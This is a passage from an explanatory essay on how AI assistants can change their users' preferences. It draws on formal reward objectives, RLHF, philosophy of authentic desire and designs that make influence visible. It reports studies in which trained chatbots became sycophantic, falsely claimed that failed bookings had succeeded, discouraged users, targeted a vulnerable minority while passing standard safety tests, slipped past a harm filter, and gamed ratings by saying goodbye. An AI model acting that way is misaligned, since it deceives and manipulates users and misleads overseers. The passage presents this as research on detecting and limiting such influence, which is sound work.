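| ParetoUD | No formula; every θ must expect at least as much reward as under π_noop | None | Often permits only doing nothing |

The matches with current methods are approximate, because developers didn't design those methods with changing preferences in mind. Real training data also mixes judgements from many people in many cognitive states.

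The initial-reward objective can reward a system for influencing a person even though it serves the preferences that person started with. If Bob is in his natural state when the developer learns his preferences, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he gave up those beliefs by chance, it would lead him back to them. This is a form of lock-in, like the January note that leads Joan's agent to keep declining Friday meetings. Asking Bob again may not help, because once influenced he would say he wanted more of the same.

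*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses "lock-in" to describe whole populations getting stuck in confident false beliefs because people and language models keep learning from each other. The researchers found that the diversity of concepts in real chatbot conversations fell around the release of new model versions, though they say this only partly supports the hypothesis.

An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, his preferences change and he dislikes it. By his initial preferences, the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one, although he would now score every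 step of that life at −10. Joan's agent could similarly push ahead with the evening openings she wanted in January until she dreaded them.

ParetoUD ("Pareto-unambiguous desirability") is the most cautious objective. It permits a policy only if the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing in every cognitive state she could reach. Among those policies, it rules out any policy if another would be better as judged from one cognitive state and no worse as judged from the rest. It permits neither influencing Bob nor encouraging Derek. But it can permit influencing Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would judge either career better than staying stuck, whether still undecided, a cook or a teacher, so the assistant may encourage one of the careers.

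Kanwal and Tran argue that caution of this kind makes alignment trivial unless developers add a way to evaluate preference changes. Taylor's case is an exception, but few of Joan's decisions would be that simple. If one possible Joan would rather the museum closed at five, an assistant following ParetoUD couldn't encourage evening openings unless that Joan gained enough in some other way.

### Why RLHF resembles the final-reward objective

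An annotator's judgement may change as she reads an answer, but in RLHF she usually gives her verdict only at the end. So if each word or part of a word counts as a step, training rewards everything in the answer that contributed to her final judgement. This can include flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Final reward gives a system an even stronger incentive to influence people than real-time reward does. In Bob's case, the incentive exists even over a single step. Exposure gets a reward of 100 as judged by the conspiracy theorist he becomes, while doing nothing gets 10 as judged by his natural self.

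Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is a stretch to treat an annotator's response to each new word as a change in preferences. The interpretation seems more reasonable for annotators who construct a preference as they read, as Ghafouri and colleagues found some appear to do. If a whole reply, rather than each word, counts as one step, RLHF looks more like the myopic objective.

Who gives the feedback also affects whose preferences training rewards an assistant for changing. Paid annotators mostly judge other people's conversations, so any incentive is to influence the annotators. That incentive affects users only if the same techniques work on them. When users rate their own conversations, the assistant can directly influence the people who decide its reward. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement or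 actions.

### Training on ratings from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what can happen when developers train an assistant on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. They repeatedly collected the model's conversations and trained it to produce more like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones.

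They tried four settings. In one, users talked to the chatbot as if it were a therapist and gave it good ratings when it supported their wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the harmful behaviour and agreeing with even extreme political views.

These users already had the preferences that the model supported. The third setting was closer to changing preferences, because users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, and many more users went ahead. But the researchers admit that their simulation was unrealistic in making these users enjoy the experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

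In the fourth setting, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool failed without their seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings if the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in such weather. This closely matches the problem in the Carroll model, since an assistant that can't satisfy a preference may still get a good rating by weakening it.

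The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer people away from booking. The filter recognised obvious lies more easily than discouraging questions. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The resulting models did, however, do better on standard safety tests.

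The model also learned to treat some users differently from others. In the therapy setting, the researchers varied how many users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behave harmfully with them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This version scored normally on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who checked only average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

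Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But language models played all the users, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns became unstable and did not make the harmful behaviour much worse. The study shows that training can teach a model to exploit users' ratings, but it doesn't test the theorem about long horizons. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

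### Training on ratings from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, and OpenAI thought the combination might have tipped the model towards sycophancy, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Sycophancy can also arise when annotators provide the feedback. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how reward models learn to give higher scores to answers that reflect the user's views.

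OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible response to flattery, which people may tire of, as they may of clickbait. But the theorem suggests that the longer the period over which satisfaction counts, the more an assistant could gain by changing what satisfies people.

Meta published a more controlled test of training on user feedback in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave this prediction, and randomly assigned users to them. Compared with the version that gave it no weight, the version that gave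 it moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts, and the version that gave it the most weight received 28% more. Users normally gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounted to about three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

The optimised versions were more cheerful, especially in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The strongest version also began saying goodbye for no reason. People often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The chatbot's helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the strongest.

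*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer effort by Meta to increase the use of its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, over 15 successive versions. Meta tested eight of these on the public in week-long randomised trials. Seven increased both how many people used the characters and how much they used them, the latter by up to 19.4%. In the other trial, the amount of use fell by 2.9%, although the company's reward model had scored the new version's replies higher than its predecessor's about 71% of the time. The developers now treat such a high rate as a warning that training has exploited flaws in the reward model.

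They also based the reward mainly on paid annotators' preferences. They used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples. They consider how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning an open question.

These experiments show that companies can train chatbots to get more approval and use from real people, but not that anyone's preferences changed. A person may send more messages because the character has become better company, or because she has come to want more of its company. The second can happen without the first, as it did in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, where some people came to want the AI more while liking it less.

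Researchers could look for an influence incentive by recruiting people who had never used a chatbot, repeating Meta's comparison of three versions with them, and measuring their preferences before and after. If stronger optimisation changed preferences more, and the people whose preferences changed most also came to give the highest ratings, training on those ratings would probably reward the change.

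### Drift without an incentive

An assistant can also change its users' preferences when nothing in its training rewards the change. As an illustration, suppose Joan likes the volunteers' newsletter to be 200 words long, but her assistant always suggests 600. Each time she uses it, her preferred length moves 2% of the remaining distance towards the suggestion. After n sessions, the share of the original gap that has closed is

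1 − 0.98^n

Half the gap has closed after about 34 sessions and 87% after 100, when Joan wants a newsletter of about 547 words. The 2% figure is invented.

If the developer measures how closely the assistant's suggestions match what Joan currently wants, the assistant will appear to be serving her better. The mismatch has shrunk from 400 words to 53, though the assistant has learned nothing about her and makes the same suggestion as on the first day. Comparing its suggestions with the length she wanted at the start would show no improvement, because that mismatch would still be 400 words.

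This drift might also stop well short of the assistant's suggestion. If Joan moved 2% of the way back towards her original preference between sessions, she would settle just under halfway, at a little less than 400 words. Some influences may fade even faster, such as the brief shift towards personal interests that Rahman and colleagues found after conversations with chatbots.

A developer who chooses between assistants by how well they agree with their users can end up rewarding drift in those users' preferences. Suppose two versions start out equally far from what their users want. In each session, one closes 2% of the remaining gap by shifting its users' preferences, and the other closes 1%. After 100 sessions, the first has closed 87% of the gap and the second 63%. The developer will keep the first version, which influenced its users more, even if the developer never meant to influence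 anyone.

### What counts as doing nothing

In the model, identifying influence requires knowing what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This is simple in Bob's case but much harder in Joan's after a year with her agent. Doing nothing could mean that the agent stays silent about one email, that she turns it off for a month, or that she never had it.

These baselines can give very different answers. Suppose Joan has come to prefer settling rota problems by email. She would still prefer email if the agent were silent for a day, so by that baseline it has hardly influenced her. But it may have influenced her a great deal if the baseline is what she would prefer had she never had the agent. Researchers who start measuring after a year will treat the preferences the agent has already changed as her natural starting point.

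The results from X suggest that turning the agent off might not undo its earlier influence. Turning it off would also leave invitations unanswered, and in the confusion Joan might decide that she wanted fewer commitments.

The same problem arises in research on social media. Carroll and colleagues list studies that compare a recommender with a chronological feed, other recommenders, random recommendations or no platform at all. In their clickbait example, they count showing news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. An email agent presents a similar choice, because an inbox without an agent still shows messages in some order.

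People whom assistants haven't influenced will become harder to find. If Joan gave up her agent, she would still receive emails her volunteers wrote with theirs. Researchers could compare her with someone who has never used an assistant, but that person probably differs from her in other ways and reads AI-written messages too.

The choice of baseline also affects the objectives meant to limit influence. Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on what would happen if the system did nothing. If doing nothing means suddenly taking away an agent Joan relies on, she might judge almost anything better than losing it, in every cognitive state she could reach. An assistant could then pass ParetoUD's desirability test partly because it had made itself hard to give up.

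Carroll and colleagues argue that the baseline is still useful in theory, and that developers should be especially careful when it is hard to define. A randomised trial with people who have never used an agent would avoid some of this difficulty, but such trials become harder to repeat with each new version because most people who receive it will already have used the last one.

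## Which changed preferences an assistant should serve

Even if developers could trace exactly how a user's preferences had changed, they would still have to decide which ones the assistant should serve. Carroll and colleagues begin their paper with the case of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

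In a second version of the story, a developer has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health would leave her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she comes to eat fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made her first request.

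Alice asks for the same meal in both versions, so her request doesn't show whether the assistant has changed what she wants. Asking whether the desire feels like her own doesn't help either, because in the second version it does.

### Three accounts of when a desire is one's own

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a person's will as the desire that produces action, and a second-order volition as wanting a certain desire to be one's will. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't endorse.

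Alice's first request expresses a second-order volition, because she expects to want fast food and doesn't want to act on that desire. If she still feels this way when she orders, the assistant has a good reason to refuse. But once she has been soothed, she wants the burger and is happy to want it. On Frankfurt's account, the desire is then her own, no matter how she came to feel this way.

Suppose Joan uses an AI tutor to learn some Portuguese for a holiday, and a year later she is reading Portuguese novels and is glad of it. By Frankfurt's account, her new taste is her own, which is the right result. But if a writing assistant nudged her into her view on the museum's entry fee without her noticing, that view is also her own by his account, because she has no wish to think otherwise. The account relies on inner conflict to identify preferences that aren't a person's own, so it misses any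 influence that works completely.

John Christman's account also considers a desire's history. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting, without distortion, on how it came about. Joan's taste for novels passes this test easily, since she knew what the tutor was doing and had asked for it. Alice might be much less content if she learned that the assistant had played down her health worries because its training rewarded it for satisfying users.

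The writing assistant is harder to judge, because Joan doesn't know there is anything to reflect on. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) propose that a person must at least be able, in principle, to become aware that her values have shifted, because otherwise she can't judge whether the shift fits her deepest commitments. They argue that unnoticed AI influence threatens this ability. But their evidence, such as the 2023 writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, is about people who didn't notice an influence, which doesn't show that they were unable to notice it. Joan could become aware of the shift if someone showed her what she had written about the fee a year earlier.

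Telling her might not settle the matter either. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the writing assistant's bias, and those participants' opinions shifted just as far. Some may have considered the influence and accepted it, while others may not have believed it applied to them. Only the first group has reflected as Christman's account requires, and researchers can't distinguish the two groups by surveying their opinions.

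Jon Elster raised a different worry in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People's wants can shrink to fit what is available without their noticing, which Elster distinguished from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. Someone who has learned to expect little can be satisfied and still be badly off. Li, citing the economist Amartya Sen, notes that preferences adapted to constrained circumstances may not reflect what people would ideally want.

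Williams and colleagues trained a simulated booking assistant that learned to put users off a trip when its booking tool failed. A user who then decides that she never wanted to see New York in winter has changed her mind in the same way as the fox in the fable. One way to check for this kind of change is to make the option available again and see whether the desire returns. If Alice stopped caring about her health because eating well had come to seem hopeless, a week of easy, healthy meals might revive her old goal. Elster's worry doesn't apply to Joan's view on the entry fee, because the writing assistant didn't take any option away from her.

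Of the three accounts, Christman's best explains why the tutor seems acceptable and the soothing assistant doesn't. But his account depends on people being able to reflect without distortion, and they increasingly use assistants to help them reflect.

### Reflecting with the assistant's help

Suppose Joan wonders whether she really wants the evening openings and talks it over with the chatbot that suggested them. If she decides she does, the chatbot has helped form both the desire and her endorsement of it. She could ask whether she trusts that endorsement, but she might consult the chatbot about that too. Philosophers raised a similar regress as an objection to Frankfurt decades ago. If a desire needs a higher-order desire to endorse it, the higher-order desire seems to need endorsing as well.

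Some evidence suggests that this is a practical problem. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested shifted people's values without recommending anything, and the shift did not show in people's favourable ratings of the conversations. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a short conversation changed people's judgments of how immoral something was. If that result holds up in larger samples, an assistant could change the standards a person uses to decide whether to endorse its influence.

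Sharma and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they looked for distorted values in real conversations. They told the language model checking them to distinguish distortion from legitimate development, and to count a case only if the user explicitly blamed the AI. For example, a user might say she felt "talked into" a moral position or resented having deferred to the assistant. If the link was unclear, the model had to answer "no" or "unknown". This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but Alice's conversations would not count because she never rejects the influence.

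The regress has limits, because Joan can also reflect alone, with her sister, or a month later. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, so a short delay may sometimes be enough. Joan's parents and teachers also shaped the values she reflects with, and nobody concludes from this that her judgement is worthless. But the objection does show that when a user comes to approve of an assistant's influence with that assistant's help, her approval is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable.

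### Freedom without an uninfluenced self

Mediation theorists such as Verbeek would say it is a mistake to look for Alice's uninfluenced preferences. Delivery apps, advertisements and her doctor's scales had shaped her eating long before the assistant did. In their view, nobody can escape such influence, so freedom lies in how people deal with it. This answers the regress, because an endorsement doesn't have to come from an uninfluenced self. But if technology shapes every preference, we can no longer object to an assistant just because it shaped this one.

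Mediation theorists can still condemn an influence that people have no chance to deal with. Alice couldn't decide how to respond to the soothing because she didn't know it was happening. Buijsman and colleagues, who draw on both Verbeek and Heidegger, explain why AI makes this difficult. Skilled users switch between relying on a tool and examining it, and they need some sign of when to switch. A radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding her breath can pause an MRI scan, but AI systems rarely give such warnings. Better warnings of errors wouldn't have helped Alice, because the assistant was working as it had been trained to when it soothed her.

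Mediation theorists have a harder time condemning an influence that a person knows about and welcomes. Suppose someone tells Alice everything the assistant did, and she doesn't mind and orders the burger. By their standard, she seems to be dealing freely with the influence. To argue that the assistant still wronged her, they would need a further claim, either about the importance of health or about how assistants ought to treat people.

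### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a way to avoid choosing between the two Alices. When a person's values change over time, Pettigrew argues, she should choose by a weighted sum of what her past, present and future selves value:

U(option) = Σ w_i u_i(option)

Here u_i is how much self i values the option, and w_i is the weight given to that self. Suppose the earlier Alice scores eating well at 10 and fast food at 0, while the later Alice scores them at 2 and 6. Eating well has the higher total if the earlier Alice gets more than about 29% of the weight.

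But an assistant can change the scores. If soothing Alice raises her later self's score for fast food from 6 to 20, eating well wins only if her earlier self gets more than about 64% of the weight. The assistant can therefore still gain by making her easier to satisfy, just as it can when training adds up her rewards as they happen. A developer could give less weight to selves produced by illegitimate influence, but would first have to decide which influence was illegitimate.

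Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that weighing selves in this way treats a person as a series of moments and ignores what makes her one person. For example, Alice's first request was an attempt to govern her later choices, and it can't do that if it is treated as just one score among several.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what a person values in ways she can't fully know beforehand. If she can't tell what her future self would value, an assistant that has studied her past can't reliably predict it for her. By holding her to her present values, it might even keep her from having the experience.

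### Simulations of anchoring to the past

Three researchers at Google DeepMind modelled this danger in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, in a society where conditions kept changing. In the simplest form of the model, with a single user, two equations describe what happens at each step:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

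V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that suit current conditions best. The user learns from experience at rate w, while the assistant pulls her towards its model with strength α. Because the assistant updates that model gradually, at rate λ, it pulls her towards her past values. The full simulations add random exploration and the influence of other people.

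If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing behind them by

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With the paper's default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, she trails twice as far behind as she would without the assistant. Raising α to 0.5 makes her trail six times as far behind, and raising λ to 0.5 as well brings this back to twice as far.

In the simulations, stronger anchoring lowered welfare and slowed recovery after sudden changes. One strongly anchored population stayed badly adapted after an extreme change but kept using its assistants heavily, because people in the model use an assistant more when it matches their values, even if those values no longer suit the world around them. The researchers call this a "trust trap".

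These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The simulated assistants can only pull people's values towards the past, and the researchers define welfare by how well people fit current conditions, so anchoring was almost bound to lower welfare. The researchers acknowledge that older values might protect people when society changes for the worse, for instance by eroding human rights. They also assume that everyone has an assistant, that all assistants behave alike, and that values change through simple, smooth pulls.

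The simulations still show that an assistant can do less harm by updating its picture of the user faster. But an assistant that updated instantly would serve whatever preferences its own soothing had produced in Alice. The researchers also propose weakening the assistant's influence whenever the user's values fall behind current conditions. To do that, a developer would need some measure of which values suit those conditions, and the researchers admit that real systems would have to rely on indirect signals.

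### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant with the norms of its role rather than with anyone's preferences. People similarly expect certain things of a good doctor or teacher, whatever a particular patient or pupil wants. The assistant would still learn what its user prefers, but the norms would govern how it used that knowledge.

They suggest several such norms. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that what she wants in one situation carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that her values can sometimes take priority over her immediate requests. It lets those values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, and might try to dissuade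 a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger.

The main advantage of these norms over a target based on preferences is that they rule out the soothing assistant without relying on Alice's later approval. An assistant that plays down a health problem to keep its user satisfied is behaving badly, however satisfied she becomes. The norms are less decisive in the first version of the story, where respect for Alice's autonomy favours ordering the food and respect for her values may favour refusing. A good human assistant might have asked at the start how Alice could cancel her instruction. If Alice had said she would need to ask twice, a day apart, the assistant would know what to do when she asked for a burger.

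Developers would have something to start from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so they are judging how an assistant should behave rather than what they want for themselves. Carroll and colleagues add that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without any theory of whose preferences count when preferences change.

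*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, scores them on one of these norms. An assistant loses five points if it directly pressures a user to change or abandon a value she has stated, and four if it tells her to act directly against that value. It loses three for subtler tactics, such as introducing counterarguments she hadn't asked for. If Alice had said how much her health mattered to her, the soothing assistant would probably lose points at first. But once she says that she values eating without guilt, an assistant could lose points for questioning that instead, or for raising an honest objection that a good friend would raise.

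The larger problem is agreeing on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide them collectively, and they don't specify exactly which changes in values are acceptable. Li warns that such processes place the burden on communities to articulate their values, so the result could depend on what support they have. The people who decide will also increasingly use assistants themselves. If years of agreeable replies have taught them to expect agreement, they may write that expectation into the norms.

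### Protecting the way values form

Buijsman and colleagues focus on how people form their values when they use AI to make decisions. They accept that some loss of independence is harmless. For example, a programmer may not mind losing the ability to write certain code unaided if she produces better code with an assistant. They consider changes in values more serious because such changes are harder to notice and to reverse. People may regain a skill if the AI is taken away, but those whose values have changed may resist changing them back.

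They predict that repeated use can gradually shift people's values in a particular area of work. The prediction goes beyond their evidence, which comes mostly from single sessions and concerns opinions and judgements about images rather than values. They also expect a greater risk for people outside the West, since systems such as ChatGPT tend to reflect American values.

Buijsman and colleagues recommend designs that interrupt users enough to make them reflect, and assistants that adapt to each user's values so that the user has less reason to adapt to the assistant's. These recommendations could conflict. An assistant that fits a user's values closely would rarely give her cause to reconsider them, and it might hold her to values she was about to outgrow. They reply that an assistant with very different values could cause more shifts than anyone could consciously review. This is a good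 argument against an assistant that ignores the user's values, but it doesn't show how closely an assistant should match them.

### Five limits on influence

In Constructive Alignment, Kanwal and Tran accept that assistants will influence preferences and try to set limits on how. The assistant would aim to improve its best estimate of the user's well-being, subject to five conditions:

| Condition | Formal requirement | Meaning |
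|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γ^t D_coh(t) ≤ ε_coh | Conflict between the user's wants, goals, commitments and values stays within a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl | Looking back at the end, the user is not too dissatisfied with what happened |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step | The user's preferences stay close enough to where they would otherwise have been |
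| Epistemic integrity | E[error(t + 1)] ≤ error(t) | Factual errors behind the user's preferences are not expected to grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | None given | The less certain the assistant is about what the user wants, the more it keeps her options open |

In the formulas, D_coh measures the user's inner conflict, and γ can give later conflict less weight. D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is, by her final preferences, θ_T, with the whole course of events, τ. Δ(t) is the gap between her expected preferences with the assistant and those under a chosen baseline.

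Judging preferences by their inner coherence gives the wrong result for Alice. When she first asks for help, her appetite conflicts with her concern for her health. The assistant could reduce this conflict by helping her eat well or by persuading her to stop worrying. Requiring her reflective endorsement doesn't protect her either, because once her worries have been soothed, she approves of everything that happened. Kanwal and Tran mention that endorsement could instead apply over a period of time, but this would help only if the period included a time when she would have objected.

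Bounded influence could protect her, if the limits were tight enough. It could also allow the Portuguese tutor, because Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor rather than with no tutor. But their formulas have two problems. They intend δ_max to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits only the size of the gap from the baseline, so an assistant could open the whole permitted gap on its first day. They also add up the gap at every step, so a single lasting change counts against the budget again each time. If a tutor leaves Joan one unit fonder of novels than the baseline would have, that counts as 100 units after 100 steps, even if nothing has changed since the first.

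Epistemic integrity is the condition the soothing assistant most clearly fails, provided that it misled Alice about her health. It might pass if it told her only true things, such as that one burger does little harm, and she stopped caring about the rest. A one-sided writing assistant could also pass if every argument it suggested was accurate. Kanwal and Tran limit this condition to factual errors so that an assistant doesn't treat moral disagreement as a mistake.

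An assistant guided by empowerment under uncertainty would tend to help Alice order her burger without cancelling her vegetable deliveries. But a developer could easily misapply this approach. When Joan decides to end the evening openings, a letter announcing a "pause" keeps more options open than one announcing the end. If the agent writes the "pause" letter against her instructions, it takes the decision away from her.

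Kanwal and Tran present the conditions as a starting point and leave the measures, limits and baselines to later research. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. They also argue that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. Joan's mail program might need only simple checks when it suggests a closing line, while an agent that keeps information about her for years would need much stronger guarantees.

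## Making an assistant's influence visible

Joan can't judge or object to her assistants' influence on her plans unless something brings it to her attention. But designers have spent decades, with good reason, trying to keep tools from drawing people's attention.

### The case for invisible tools

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman became the best-known advocate of invisible tools. *The invisible computer* (Norman, 1998) compares the personal computer with Edison's phonograph, which took early users two weeks to master. Norman wanted computers to become as easy to use as a cassette player. He thought most people "just want to get on with life" and care about what a technology does for them, not about the technology itself. He proposed replacing the all-purpose computer with simple devices, each made for one task.

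His argument applies to assistants too. If Joan has forty emails to answer, a program that explains each suggestion could be worse than no program at all, because it would take her attention away from Ray. Delays are an even bigger problem for someone who speaks through a speech-generating device.

But a cassette player plays the tape its owner chose, while an assistant contributes words, reasons and rankings of its own. So Norman's argument, though a good reason to hide the effort of operating an assistant, is a much weaker reason to hide what the assistant contributes. Joan might be glad to accept suggestions without thinking about which key to press, and still want to know that her agent ranks volunteers by how fast they answer email.

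### When a tool should reappear

Wheeler is content for simple tools to stay invisible, but he wants smart ones to occasionally attract their users' attention. The architect Usman Haque proposes that people hold a kind of conversation with a computer-controlled building and compare their idea of a space with the building's. Wheeler considers this idea but doubts that people usually want technology they might have to argue with.

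Wheeler illustrates a middle way by contrasting Muzak with ordinary music. The Muzak Corporation piped specially flattened versions of popular songs into workplaces, playing calm music when workers were energetic and livelier music when they flagged. It wanted workers to hear the music without listening to it. Wheeler would like smart tools to be more like ordinary music, which attracts attention even when nothing has gone wrong. Road signs and a map app's spoken directions already work this way, because a driver can notice and question them without stopping.

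Wheeler admits that the idea is speculative. In Joan's case, the agent could put "sorted by speed of reply" above its list of volunteers. This would take her a second to read and might remind her of the slow replier who never misses a shift. A label like "sorted by your assistant" would give her nothing to check. Even a good label only gives her the chance to judge the list, and she may still accept a bad one.

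Susser proposes three remedies for hidden influence. Designers should sometimes add visible seams, places where an otherwise smooth product shows users how it is influencing them. Companies should be open about the effects they intend and how they achieve them. Companies should also have a strict duty of care to build systems that clearly advance their users' interests, because they often profit from not doing so and hidden influence is hard to detect.

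Seams make an assistant less likely to fade from notice, but Susser accepts that they also make a product less pleasant to use. Openness helps when people notice a tool but misunderstand it. Uber's drivers, for example, could see the coloured map but needed to know why the prices had disappeared. A duty of care could protect Joan even if she never noticed anything, but it would be hard to enforce if a company could defend itself by pointing to user satisfaction that its own assistant had produced.

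### Prompts to think first

For years, researchers have tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people so that they think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by hiding the advice until they have committed to their own answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early experiment, found that these interruptions reduced overreliance (accepting bad advice) more than explanations of the advice did. It also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. The interruptions mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

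Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Combining them with the what-if questions may have been no better, or even worse. People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a developer who chose between the two by user preference would have picked the one that reduced overreliance less.

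Prompts can also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three forcing methods in the study reduced the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

These studies measured whether people accepted poor advice, not whether their preferences changed. Prompts may still help with preferences, because Bhat and colleagues found that writers often turned to the assistant's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas. If Joan first listed her own reasons for and against an entry fee, she could draw on those as well as the assistant's. However, people who practised the tissue task alone before getting the AI's advice still made many of the AI's mistakes.

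Researchers could repeat the writing experiments with an editor that shows no suggestions until the writer has noted three points of their own. A comparison group would spend the same time on an unrelated task before seeing suggestions, so that researchers could separate the benefit of thinking first from any benefit of the delay. Noting the points would take each user a few minutes, which is reasonable for a page to the trustees but too long for a two-line email.

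### Warnings at the moment of influence

General warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its effect on people's opinions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested more specific warnings. They built a cartoon dog that watches a conversation with a chatbot and alerts the user to five manipulative behaviours, including flattery, favouring a brand, and "sneaking", which means changing content beyond what the user asked for without making the change obvious. A separate AI model detects these behaviours.

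In the experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and to research a presentation, and the researchers had scripted it to manipulate them in both conversations. In the control group, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. With warnings that appeared as the manipulation happened, they followed 53.7%. Explaining the tactics beforehand made no significant difference. When people also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either the control group or the group with simple warnings. With only about 30 people in each group, the study can't show that the extra writing made the warnings less effective.

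The warnings reduced compliance without making people noticeably more aware of manipulation. Across all the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, even though they could. The warnings may just have made people wary of whatever the chatbot had recommended. That would be useful when a warning is correct, but the paper cites evidence that a faulty monitor can lead people away from accurate information.

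People also get used to repeated warnings, though changing how the warnings look slows this down. Daily use of an assistant would produce many more alerts than two short tasks did, so such a system would probably work less well after a year than in a single session. The monitor's main attraction is that it is independent of the chatbot, so Joan wouldn't have to ask the chatbot whether it was influencing her. The researchers chose a freely available model so that the monitor might eventually run on her own computer. She would still have to trust the monitor's judgement of what counts as manipulation.

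A less intrusive alternative is to show writers how closely their text follows an assistant's. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story, with an AI suggestion on screen for some of the tasks. They measured how similar each text was to the suggestion, using texts written without AI as a baseline. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment.

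Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that displays such measures live. Unlike a record of accepted words, it could detect a borrowed idea that the writer had rephrased. They tried it on only four people, who seemed to become more aware of what they were reusing. Nobody knows whether this would have protected their opinions. A high score could also trouble Joan needlessly if she and the assistant had independently produced the same obvious argument.

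### Questions instead of suggestions

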